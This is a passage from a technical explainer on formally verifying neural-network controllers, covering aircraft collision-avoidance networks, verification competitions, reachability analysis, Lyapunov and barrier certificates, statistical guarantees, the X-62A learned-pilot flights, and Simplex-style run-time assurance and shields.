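Vibecheck, one of the three tools with a perfect result on the aircraft networks, is largely machine-written. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and it came second overall. Relying on it therefore means using one synthesised program to check another. The competition provides some evidence that this is reasonable. Vibecheck had no incorrect results in the main track, while eight of the 13 tools had at least one, counting those that reported a violation without a valid counterexample.

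Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that a property holds is harder to check, because the tools need not produce a proof that another program could inspect. The organisers mark such a claim as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. They want to require checkable proofs in the long term. Until then, an assessor can at least run several independently written tools and compare their answers.

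### Narrow regions and single networks

The property about an intruder straight ahead covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, bearings within 3.4 degrees of dead ahead, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. This region is about one part in 40 million of the network's input range. At those speeds, the two aircraft close the gap in under a second, so a turn of 3 degrees a second can hardly make any difference. The proof shows that the network behaves consistently in this region, but the outcome of such an encounter depends on the advice the pilot received much earlier.

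Other properties are much broader. The one that Reluplex could not settle in 2017 covers every distance, angle and speed, and forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large. But it still describes only one of the 45 networks, at one moment. In flight, the system switches between networks as the time and the previous advisory change, and each turn alters the geometry for the next decision. As with the tank, a series of individually permitted decisions can end in failure. Ruling that out requires a proof about the whole loop.

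### Rounding errors

Verification methods usually treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but computers round the results of arithmetic. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two computers can therefore run the same network, add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different scores. When two advisories have nearly equal scores, this can change which one is selected, even if the proof for real numbers is correct.

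Reluplex also rounds, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence but does not guarantee a correct answer.

The competition faced the same problem when judging counterexamples. In earlier years, the organisers accepted those that missed a requirement by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both would be counted as correct. In 2026 they ran every counterexample on a fixed version of the software. They gave full credit to near misses of up to 0.0001 in the output, but no longer let a near miss overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues note that borderline cases can still depend on how a particular computer runs the network.

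They do not report a proved property that failed on real hardware, so the size of this risk is unclear. Engineers can reduce it by proving a stronger property, for instance that "clear of conflict" scores at least 0.01 points worse than another advisory. The proof then holds despite any rounding error smaller than that margin. Some tools also account for rounding. PyRAT, another of the three that settled every aircraft problem, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

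### Safety nets

None of the ten properties requires a network to match the table everywhere. Safety nets do this by keeping a list of the network's mistakes. Christensen and colleagues built them for HCAS and VCAS in four steps:

1. Train each network on every entry in its table.
2. Run the trained network on every entry again and compare its advisory with the table's.
3. Store each entry where they differ, along with the table's advisory.
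4. In flight, round the current situation to the nearest entry and check the stored list. If the entry is on the list, use the stored advisory. Otherwise, use the network's.

The combined program matches the table at every entry, because the list supplies the table's advisory wherever the network's differs. Proving this needs no solver, since the number of entries is finite and the computer has checked them all. The aim is for the network to memorise the table. Developers normally hold back some data to test a network on new cases, but here there are none. A poor network makes the list longer, but the combined program still gives the correct result.

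| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Table entries | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored list | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

On a workstation, both systems took less than a tenth of a millisecond to produce each advisory, and ACAS X needs only one advisory per second.

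Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4,096 MiB that a table-based ACAS X would need. The HCAS total is about 860 times smaller, and the VCAS total about 18 times smaller. But the 4,096 MiB figure is for a much fuller system. HCAS has only 2.2 million entries, so a plain list of its advisories, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB, less than half the size of its safety net. A plain list for VCAS would take about 35 MiB, compared with 223 MiB for its safety net.

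For HCAS, the networks alone take up more space than the plain list. For VCAS, the excess size comes mainly from the storage format, which uses about 280 bytes per stored mistake. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a format using 17 bytes per mistake would shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, making it smaller than the plain list. They also estimate that the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion entries per network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS, and they expect its safety net to be considerably larger. The results show that the method gives exact agreement, but they don't yet show that it would make the standardised system small enough to use on an aircraft.

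The guarantee also depends on the computer that runs the network, because Step 2 records the mistakes the network makes on the developers' machine. If the aircraft's computer rounds differently, the network could choose a different advisory where two have nearly equal scores, and so make a mistake at a table entry that is not on the list. Developers would therefore have to repeat the comparison on the aircraft's hardware, which is feasible because it only involves running the network a few million times.

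### Between the grid points

A real encounter almost never falls exactly on a table entry. HCAS has entries for every 9 degrees of bearing, so rounding to the nearest one can shift the intruder by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 20,000 feet, that is almost 1,600 feet to one side. The distances in the table are 25 feet apart at close range, 2,000 feet apart between 5,000 and 21,000 feet, and 8,000 feet apart at the far end.

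The original table-based systems do not round in this way. They interpolate, which means that they blend the scores of the surrounding entries in proportion to how close each one is. The difference can change the advice. Suppose a higher score is better, and two neighbouring entries have these invented scores:

| Distance | Weak left | Clear of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 feet | 10 | 4 |
| 7,000 feet | 7 | 9 |

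For an intruder at 6,200 feet, the nearest entry is 7,000 feet, so the safety net gives "clear of conflict". The original system interpolates, which gives weak left a score of $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 7 = 8.2$ and clear of conflict a score of $0.4 \times 4 + 0.6 \times 9 = 7.0$, so it would advise a turn. Both programs agree with the table at every entry, but they disagree with each other everywhere between 6,000 and 6,500 feet.

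An earlier kind of safety net, from 2021, did cover the inputs between table entries. Christensen and colleagues report that its developers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools, including Reluplex, to check the network across each whole box. They added any box they could not confirm to the stored list. This gives a guarantee for continuous inputs, but the developers checked only one time value and one pair of speeds, and their networks took up at least 122 megabytes. Christensen and colleagues covered every entry in two complete, though simplified, systems, but without a guarantee between entries. They leave combining the two approaches to future work.

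### The table as specification

Christensen and colleagues treat the table as the formal specification and argue that exact agreement with it meets several of the European regulator's requirements for learned software. The table is an unusual specification because, like Thompson's chess table, it contains no reasons and nobody can read it.

Thompson's calculation proved his table correct because the rules of chess are exact. The ACAS X calculation relies on estimates of how pilots and aircraft behave, and on someone's decision about how many nuisance alerts to accept for each collision avoided. If an estimate is wrong, the table is optimal only for an inaccurate model, and a safety net reproduces the table exactly. Katz and colleagues report that a network sometimes outperforms the table because it varies smoothly between entries, so a safety net can even make the system worse by reversing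 every departure from the table.

Assessors can still examine the costs and probabilities used to compute the table. There are far fewer of these than table entries, and people can debate them, compare them with flight records and test changes in simulation. This is a better use of an expert's time than reading entries, though it would not catch a programming error in the calculation.

A third approach is to check the table's advice against the physics of flight. Katz and colleagues cite 2015 work by Jeannin and colleagues, who used formal methods on an ACAS X controller in table form to look for regions of inputs in which the aircraft cannot collide. Such an analysis could expose a dangerous entry that every faithful copy of the table would preserve. Katz and colleagues suggest combining this kind of analysis with Reluplex to verify that following the networks' advisories avoids collisions.

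## Proving that a learned controller and its plant stay safe together

To prove that a whole series of decisions is safe, a verifier has to follow the network and the plant together. Developers of such verifiers compare their tools on shared problems every year at the ARCH workshop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round for neural network controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 problems on the same hardware. The networks have at most about a thousand units, far fewer than the largest ones that verifiers can check in isolation, and no plant has more than 12 state variables.

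### Cars, a spacecraft and aircraft

In one problem, a car is driving at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind another, when the car in front suddenly brakes. A network sets the rear car's acceleration ten times a second. For the next five seconds, the rear car must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance it covers in 1.4 seconds, a total of 52 metres at the starting speed. All four tools proved that the car keeps this gap.

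In another, a 12 kg spacecraft approaches a second one to dock, starting 70 to 106 metres away along each of two axes. Its speed limit at a distance of $r$ metres is $0.2 + 0.00205\,r$ metres per second, so it must slow down as it gets closer. The network must keep it within this limit for 40 seconds. Nobody managed to prove this for the full range of starting conditions. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to the curved shape of the limit, but the spacecraft can also start very close to the limit. At the nearest corner of the starting region, it may already be moving at 0.396 metres per second, where the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach found a proof in about seven seconds after its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

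| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.1 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 s | proved, 0.6 s | refuted, 0.03 s | proved, 4.1 s |
| Airplane | refuted, 6.8 s | refuted, 6.1 s | no result | refuted, 1.9 s |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | no result | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | undecided | no result | no result | undecided |

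Docking and one version of cart-pole were the only problems that no tool fully settled. CORA proved the cart-pole version after its developers shrank the range of each starting value to 40% of its original size.

The competition also included the VCAS networks from the previous section, this time in a closed loop. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending at one of four speeds. The height difference must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. The tools assumed a fixed pilot response instead of covering every mixture of responses. With an intermediate response, they proved the requirement for descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and refuted it for 25.5 and 28.5. With the worst response, only the slowest descent met the requirement.

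These refutations are sound, but they reveal little about the networks, and the specification needs review. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, is only 99.5 feet above it two seconds later, even if the pilot immediately pulls up at a third of gravity, the strongest response the benchmark allows. No controller could have passed. This is also not a near-collision by the benchmark's own definition, which requires the aircraft to be within 500 feet horizontally as well. When the test ends, they are still at least 15 seconds from losing their horizontal separation.

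### Following every possible state

The competition tools use reachability analysis. Like VESPA, they follow the whole set of states the plant might begin in, but the controller is now a neural network instead of a decision tree. For each control step, the tool does the following:

1. Enclose all the commands the network could give for states in the current set.
2. Put the states and commands through the plant's equations, including the moments between sensor readings.
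3. Enclose the result in a set with a simple shape, and repeat from there.

Like VESPA's boxes, the enclosures are a little too large. If none touches the unsafe region before the time limit, the loop is safe, but if one does, that may be a false alarm caused by the extra size.

A plant with a single number $x$ as its state shows how quickly the enlargement can take over. Left alone, $x$ grows by 20% at each step, and the controller adds a command $u$:

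$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = -0.5\,x_t.$

Together these give $x_{t+1} = 0.7\,x_t$, so the state shrinks towards zero. Suppose it starts between −0.1 and 0.1 and must never reach 1. A crude tool computes the range of $1.2x$, which is ±0.12, and the range of $u$, which is ±0.05, and adds them to get ±0.17. It has forgotten that $u$ is negative whenever $x$ is positive. At every step the true range shrinks by a factor of 0.7 while the computed range grows by a factor of 1.7:

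| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest true value of $x$ | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| Largest computed value | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.289 | 0.491 | 0.835 | 1.420 |

At step 5 the tool can no longer prove that the loop is safe, although the state has come six times closer to zero.

Better tools keep track of how the command depends on the state. If a tool can establish that the network's output is $-0.5x$ give or take 0.01, the next state is $0.7x$ give or take 0.01, and the computed range never grows. But with a nonlinear plant and a network of hundreds of units, a tool can keep only part of this dependence, and the resulting error can build up as in the table. For example, simulated runs of the docking spacecraft looked stable, while CORA's computed set exploded. The cart-pole network gives a new command every 0.02 seconds, so error can accumulate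 over 500 steps in a ten-second run.

The usual remedy is to split the starting set and follow each piece separately. In the crude calculation above, halving the width of each piece adds little more than one step. For a plant with six uncertain starting values, halving the width in every direction multiplies the number of pieces by 64. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces for the quadrotor, a drone that must climb to a height of about 1 metre and stay there. JuliaReach could prove this only for a starting range a hundred times narrower in each direction.

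### Certificates

A certificate is a function of the state. Checking a few inequalities about a single step of the loop proves a property of every later step too, so there is no need to follow the loop step by step.

A Lyapunov function $V$ works like a measure of energy that keeps running down. Let $g(x)$ be the state that follows $x$, and let $x^*$ be the state where the plant should settle. The conditions are

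$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \text{ everywhere else}, \qquad V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x),$

where $\kappa$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. $V$ loses at least the fraction $\kappa$ at every step, so the state approaches $x^*$. In the example, $V(x) = x^2$ is a certificate, because $(0.7x)^2 = 0.49x^2$ and $\kappa$ is therefore 0.51. This one line of algebra covers every starting state and any number of steps, whereas the crude reachability calculation gave out after four.

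With a neural network in the loop, the third condition usually holds only in some region around $x^*$, and the state must not leave it. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial for control engineers, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) choose a box around $x^*$ and a level $\rho$. For every state in the box, the verifier must show that either $V(x) \ge \rho$, or $V$ falls as required and the next state is still in the box. The system then moves from any state in the box with $V$ below $\rho$ to another such state with a lower $V$, so it stays in that region. The certificate does not cover states where $V$ is $\rho$ or higher.

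A barrier function $h$ only has to keep the plant out of danger. It is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside. If $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes as the plant moves, the condition throughout the safe set is

$\dot h \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$

for some positive $\alpha$. Deep inside the safe set, $h$ may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. For a loop that moves in steps, the corresponding condition is $h(g(x)) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x)$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

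Suppose the learned command in the example is off by some amount $w$ of at most 0.03, so that the next state is $0.7x + w$. If $x$ is within 0.1 of zero, the next state is at most $0.07 + 0.03 = 0.1$ from zero, and the state can never get out of this range. The function $h(x) = 0.1 - |x|$ is a barrier certificate for it, because

$h(g(x)) \ge 0.1 - 0.7\,|x| - 0.03 = 0.7\,h(x).$

The Lyapunov certificate $x^2$ no longer works, since an error of 0.03 can push the state away from zero even when it starts there. The engineer can still prove that $x$ stays within 0.1 of zero, but not that it eventually settles at zero.

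Marzari and colleagues point out that certificates shift the burden of verification without removing it. The verifier still has to find a suitable function and prove that the inequalities hold at every point of a region. If the function is a neural network, that network has to be verified too.

### Finding a certificate

α,β-CROWN, the verifier in the tutorial, is the tool that won the 2026 competition for networks in isolation. Li and colleagues combine the controller, the plant's equations and the certificate into a single formula, and the tool has to show that this formula stays positive throughout a box. It first looks for a violation by moving from many starting points in whichever direction lowers the formula's value. If it finds none, it computes a guaranteed lower bound for the whole box. If the bound is negative, it splits the box and tries again on each piece, with tens of thousands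 of pieces at a time on a graphics processor. The outcome is "verified", "falsified" or, when time runs out, "unknown".

Reluplex searches for exact solutions, whereas α,β-CROWN computes bounds by enclosing each nonlinear operation between two straight lines. For a ReLU unit whose input $z$ lies between −1 and 1, one valid pair is 0 from below and $0.5z + 0.5$ from above. At $z = 0$ the true output is 0, but the upper line allows 0.5. After a split at zero, the unit is a straight line on each half and the gap disappears. Splitting therefore helps much more here than in the crude calculation above.

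The verifier can also help produce the certificate. In counterexample-guided synthesis, a learner proposes a controller and a certificate, the verifier searches for a state that violates the conditions, and the learner trains on that state before proposing again. Suppose the learner first proposes $u = -0.1x$ with $V = x^2$. The closed-loop system is then $x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t$, and the verifier returns $x = 0.5$, where $V$ rises from 0.25 to 0.3025. The learner changes the control to $u = -0.5x$. $V$ now falls from 0.25 to 0.1225 at that state, and the verifier finds no other violation. One counterexample was enough because the controller has only one number to adjust. With a neural network, fixing a violation at one state can create one at another, and the synthesis may never finish.

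Li and colleagues report that the method also often needs a specially designed starting point, and that the networks it produces can be hard to verify even when they are correct. They recommend adding the verifier's bounds to the training, so that the learner adjusts the network to raise the guaranteed lower bound on each piece of the region, as well as correcting the individual states where it failed. For a simulated drone flying in two dimensions, this produced a network that took a fifth of the time to verify.

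The ARCH competition provides separate evidence that training affects how hard a proof is. In one problem, a robot must drive around an obstacle using one of two controllers, the first trained on single states and the second on sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. Engineers who know they will need a proof can therefore make it much faster by planning for it before training.

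### Repairing a controller that fails

When a proof attempt fails, engineers can retrain the controller, but that may introduce new faults elsewhere. ReachECO, the method presented in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026), changes only the decisions that caused the failure. It works on learned controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and assign one action to each. The controllers run as logic circuits, and the verifier reads the exact action from them instead of estimating a network's output.

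The faulty decision may come several steps before the accident, as with the tank and its learned threshold of 90. With an inflow of 6, the readings 89, 95 and 101 lead to an overflow. At 95 the program already commands "open", so no change at that step can prevent the overflow. ReachECO would go back one step to the reading of 89, try "open" there, and check that the level then stays safe for two steps instead of one. If that failed, it would go back further and require a longer safe continuation. If it reaches the starting state without finding one, it reports "unknown".

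Repairs can conflict, because two dangerous situations may pass through the same cell and need different actions there. ReachECO gives all the requirements to a constraint solver, which looks for one action per cell that satisfies them together and stays close to the original controller. It then repeats the verification on the repaired loop. Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the method returns as repaired is safe in the model, either up to a stated number of steps or for all time.

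In one experiment, a car had to steer past two obstacles. The original controller completed 1,000 simulated runs without a violation, but verification failed at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed verification. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether they had removed a rare fault or only satisfied an overcautious calculation, since the simulated runs almost never visited some of the changed cells. This hardly matters to an assessor as long as the changes are harmless, because only the repaired controller has a proof.

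They also certified three controllers for spacecraft docking. The proofs start from a larger region than the competition's and cover the whole approach to the docking point, which takes more than 850 steps. One controller needed no changes, and the worst needed changes to 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of its total. They used their own controllers, so the competition's docking problem remains open. When they simulated the competition's network, every run from their starting region was safe, but about 5% of runs from a 130-metre starting circle were unsafe, so a safety proof for their region would not have covered the circle.

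### Statistical guarantees

For plants too complicated for either kind of proof, engineers can fall back on sampling with a stated margin of error. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, July 2026) builds this into the training. Its algorithm randomly changes a network's weights and keeps moving them in the direction that improves the results. It then tests the network on randomly drawn scenarios, each with a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. Any scenario in which the network fails is added to the training set, and training resumes. The algorithm stops when a long enough series of tests turns up no failure.

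With both of its parameters set to 1%, as in the experiments, the resulting certificate gives at least 99% confidence that a random scenario has at most a 1% probability of leading to a failure. The reasoning is the same as for the Sizewell B software. If the failure probability were above 1%, the chance of $N$ clean runs in a row would be below $0.99^N$, which drops under 1% at $N = 459$. SMC-ES requires well over 1,000 clean runs. A stricter count is sensible when an algorithm tests one candidate after another, because each candidate is another chance for a pass by luck.

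Curcio and colleagues used the same test, for safety only, on 25 published policies for simulated walking and hopping robots, and only six passed. Their own method produced a certified policy for every task they tried, even with random errors of about 1% in the sensors and motors. One task required a humanoid robot to run without falling. That task took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, or about 10,900 hours on one. Ordinary training methods need 5 to 20 hours with a single graphics processor.

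The certificate does not support the paper's claim that the humanoid is guaranteed never to fall, whatever its starting state. A robot that falls in one run out of 100 satisfies the bound, and so does one that always falls from some rare starting position. The cart-pole tree that failed from 12 of 100 million starts would almost certainly earn this certificate. The bound itself has up to a 1% chance of being wrong, and it applies only to scenarios drawn in the same way as the tests. Engineers can ask for a smaller failure probability, but the number of failure-free runs they need grows in proportion, reaching about 4.6 million for a probability of one in a million.

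The method needs only a simulator, not equations that a verifier can analyse. A 1% bound may be good enough for a warehouse robot that falls on a mat, but it is far too weak for a reactor shutdown system.

### When the plant differs from the model

The main objection to all this work is that the proofs and bounds apply to a model, while people need the real plant to be safe. Some of the ARCH models are clearly meant to test the tools. The airplane model, for example, sets mass, moments of inertia and gravity to 1, and its equations include aerodynamic forces in the control forces.

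A small modelling choice can change a verification result. In the single-pendulum problem, the network must bring the pendulum to within 1 radian of upright in half a second and hold it there for another half second. Three tools proved this requirement for a network that reads the sensors every 0.05 seconds and holds each command until the next reading, as it would on a computer. immrax, which can only model a network that adjusts its command continuously, found a run that misses the deadline. Each result can be correct for its own model. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) had traced the same disagreement to this difference a year earlier in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*.

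One reply is to prove safety for a whole range of plants by treating the mismatch as a disturbance of limited size. Li and colleagues give a condition that α,β-CROWN can check. Suppose that at every step

$V(\text{next state}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x) + \psi(w),$

where $\psi(w)$ measures the size of the disturbance $w$ and never exceeds $\nu$. If $\nu/\kappa \le \rho$, and the next state always stays inside the box, a plant that starts with $V$ at or below $\rho$ remains there. In the one-number example, $V = |x|$, $\kappa = 0.3$ and $\nu = 0.03$ give $\rho = 0.1$, the same range as before.

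The 0.03 must cover every kind of error. Suppose the plant's growth factor could be anywhere between 1.1 and 1.3 instead of exactly 1.2. While $x$ is within 0.1 of zero, this shifts the next state by up to 0.01, which leaves only 0.02 for errors in the learned command. A correct proof for this range does not cover a plant whose true factor is 1.5. With that factor, the state no longer shrinks, and a steady error of 0.03 carries it from zero past 0.1 in four steps.

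Somebody therefore has to justify the range. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to learn a plant model from measurements while forcing it to respect physical laws such as conservation of energy. Some of these methods also estimate how uncertain each prediction is. These estimates are a better basis for the range than a guess, but they are usually statistical, so a proof that uses one is only as certain as the estimate.

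The other reply is to keep checking the model while the plant runs, by comparing each measurement with the model's prediction. If $x$ is 0.06, the next value should be 0.042 give or take 0.03, so anything above 0.072 means an assumption behind the proof has failed. A reading of 0.09 would raise the alarm while the state is still within its safe range of 0.1. This check differs from a shield, a program that overrides the controller's unsafe actions, because a shield that relies on the same faulty model can make the same mistake.

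The warning doesn't always come in time. Suppose the threshold is 88 and the tank's ageing drain valve takes two seconds to open. With an inflow of 4, successive readings can be just under 88, 92, 96 and 100. The last should have been no more than 92, so the check detects the fault just before the tank overflows. With an inflow of 6, the readings can be just under 88, 94, 100 and 106. The reading just under 100 still agrees with the model, and by the next one the tank has overflowed. A model check works best against wear that shows up first in mild conditions, and it needs enough margin for an operator or a fallback controller to act on the alarm.

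## Learned pilots in a fighter aircraft, with a trusted controller in reserve

Engineers who cannot prove that a learned program is safe can instead limit what it can do. They pair it with a simpler program they trust, and a monitor hands control to the simpler program before it is too late for that program to keep the plant safe. Since December 2022, the US Air Force has used this kind of arrangement to let learned programs fly a fighter jet with people on board.

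### The X-62A flights

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA, the US defence research agency, used it in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme to test learned control programs, or agents, in dogfights. The best agent beat an Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator in 2020, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that built the simulation. Agents from four developers flew the X-62A itself in December 2022, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

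A learned pilot can choose the manoeuvres and leave the control surfaces to existing software. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew a simulated X-62A by setting engine power, roll rate and load factor (the force the pilot feels, as a multiple of gravity). On the real aircraft, lower-level software turns roll and load commands into movements of the elevator, ailerons and rudder (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026).

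The U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, shared between ACE and an Air Force programme on longer-range combat. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 flights for ACE between December 2022 and September 2023. Both counts include December 2022, so they should not be added together. In September 2023 the agents fought a real F-16 with a human pilot, first in defensive manoeuvres and then in nose-to-nose attacks. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in 1.1 seconds. The Air Force and DARPA have not disclosed how often the agents won.

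Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Engineers could swap one agent for another in minutes and fly an updated agent within hours. Aerospace America reports that they often made changes overnight and uploaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or already in the air. Nobody could have repeated a long series of tests at that pace, let alone a proof, so the case for safety had to rest on something that did not change.

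The aircraft's system of "safety trips" dates from the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental program, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that because of the trips, no test carried more risk than ordinary flying in an F-16.

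The safety pilots could also disengage the agent themselves, but they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but automatic trips may still have ended some of the engagements, and the number of trips would be better evidence of how the agents flew.

### Newer flights and an older one

A test pilot's paper, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), notes that the X-62A did not yet use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. It began using such sensors in flights in April 2026, when an agent steered the aircraft to intercept another using live data from an infrared sensor. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, counts 27 intercepts over eight flights. Meanwhile, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the school put an outside developer's agent on the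 aircraft and tested additional rules to keep such agents within limits set by the user.

In February, The Aviationist (2026) reported on an agent for evading missiles, again with test pilots on board who could disengage it. By July, an agent was flying a converted standard F-16, in which the pilot flips a switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) says the conversion did not alter the jet's core software. It plans to test several agents on a fleet of these aircraft.

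Learning programs had flown in a jet long before ACE. In 2006 NASA let a neural network on a modified F-15 learn during flight while engineers simulated failures, according to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. The network adjusted how strongly the flight controls responded while a human pilot flew, but it did not choose manoeuvres. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues report that the approach showed promise when the simulated damage made the aircraft unstable, but gave little or no benefit when a control surface failed. It was also prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses get out of step and reinforce each other. This can happen even when the pilot and the network each behave reasonably.

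### The Simplex arrangement

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the general idea, known as Simplex, in 2001. A main controller does the work and may be as complicated as its developers like. A monitor watches the plant, and a switching rule determines when a simpler fallback controller must take over. The aviation industry calls the approach run-time assurance, and the standards body ASTM has published a standard for it. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) was written for unmanned aircraft, but its terms fit the X-62A well:

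| Simplex | ASTM's term | On the X-62A |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller | complex function | the learned agent |
| Monitor | safety monitor | the checks on more than 200 limits |
| Switching rule | trigger threshold | the aircraft approaches a limit |
| Fallback controller | recovery function | automatic stabilisation, then the safety pilot |

ASTM requires strong evidence for the monitor, the switch and the fallback, but not for the complex function. Developers can therefore revise the complex function after approval with little rework, much as the ACE teams did overnight. ASTM also warns developers not to use the arrangement to make up for a badly designed main controller.

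A person can fill either role. Many F-16s have an automatic system that prevents them from flying into the ground, with the human pilot as the unproved main controller. When the system predicts a crash, it takes over, rolls the wings level, pulls up, and returns control once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain.

The standard guarantees safety only in states where at least one monitor can detect trouble and at least one fallback can keep the aircraft safe. Engineers work out which states each monitor and each fallback can handle. Designers must compute the region where the guarantee holds before the first flight, and keep the aircraft inside it.

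### When to hand over

A monitor that waits until the plant breaks a limit is too late. Let $R$ be the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the fallback can take over now and keep the plant safe from then on. Let $\Delta$ be the time until the monitor's next check, and let $\text{Reach}(x,\Delta)$ be all the states that the plant can get to from $x$ by then, whatever the main controller commands. The main controller may stay in charge only if

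$\text{Reach}(x,\Delta) \subseteq R.$

At each check, the fallback takes over immediately if the plant could reach an unrecoverable state before the next check. A plant that starts in $R$, the set of recoverable states, therefore never leaves it. Either every state it can reach before the next check is recoverable, or the fallback takes over from the present state, which the previous check ensured would be recoverable. The argument does not depend on how the main controller works, so it holds for any agent that engineers install.

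For the tank from the first section, the fallback can be a program that always commands "open". If the drain is closed, the level can rise by another 6 units before the command takes effect, so the state is recoverable only below 94. If the drain is already open, any level below 100 is recoverable. Suppose the monitor checks every second and the drain is closed. If the main controller commands "closed" again, the level can be 6 units higher at the next check, and it must still be below 94. The main controller can therefore keep control only at readings below 88. With the drain open, the same reasoning gives a limit of 98.

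The unsafe learned rule, with its threshold of 90, is now harmless. In the trial that overflowed on the first filling, the fallback would command "open" at the reading of 89. The level would still reach 95 because of the delay, then drop to 91. The drain would be open by the reading of 95, so the learned rule would get control back after one second.

The less often the monitor checks, the earlier the fallback has to take over. If it checked every three seconds, the level could rise by 18 units between checks, and the fallback would have to take over at 76. Delays in switching have the same effect, so ASTM requires designers to account for the full time from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

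### Shields

Simplex temporarily replaces the whole controller, whereas a shield checks each command and replaces only the unsafe ones.

A hypothetical aircraft that must not go below height 0 illustrates how a shield computes which commands are safe. The aircraft's sink rate is the number of levels it loses per step, from 0 to 3. At each step, the controller can pull up to lower the sink rate by 1, hold to keep it the same, or push down to raise it by 1. Pulling up at a rate of 0 or pushing down at a rate of 3 leaves the rate unchanged. The aircraft then descends by its new sink rate.

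The computation starts by assuming that every combination of height and sink rate from 0 up is safe, then crosses out those from which every command leads below 0 or to a combination already crossed out. At height 1 with a sink rate of 3, even pulling up loses two levels, so the first round removes this combination. It also removes height 0 with a sink rate of 2 or 3. At height 2 with a sink rate of 3, pulling up leads to height 0 with a sink rate of 2. That is not yet a crash, but the first round has removed it, so the second round removes height 2 as well. The third round finds nothing more. The safe commands are those that lead to a remaining combination:

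| Height | Sink rate 0 | Sink rate 1 | Sink rate 2 | Sink rate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | any | any | pull or hold | pull |
| 3 | any | any | pull or hold | pull |
| 2 | any | pull or hold | pull | too late |
| 1 | any | pull or hold | pull | too late |
| 0 | pull or hold | pull | too late | too late |

If a learned controller commands "push" at height 2 with a sink rate of 1, the shield can substitute "hold", and the learned controller chooses again at the next step. If gusts could change the outcome, the computation would keep a command only if every possible outcome remained safe.

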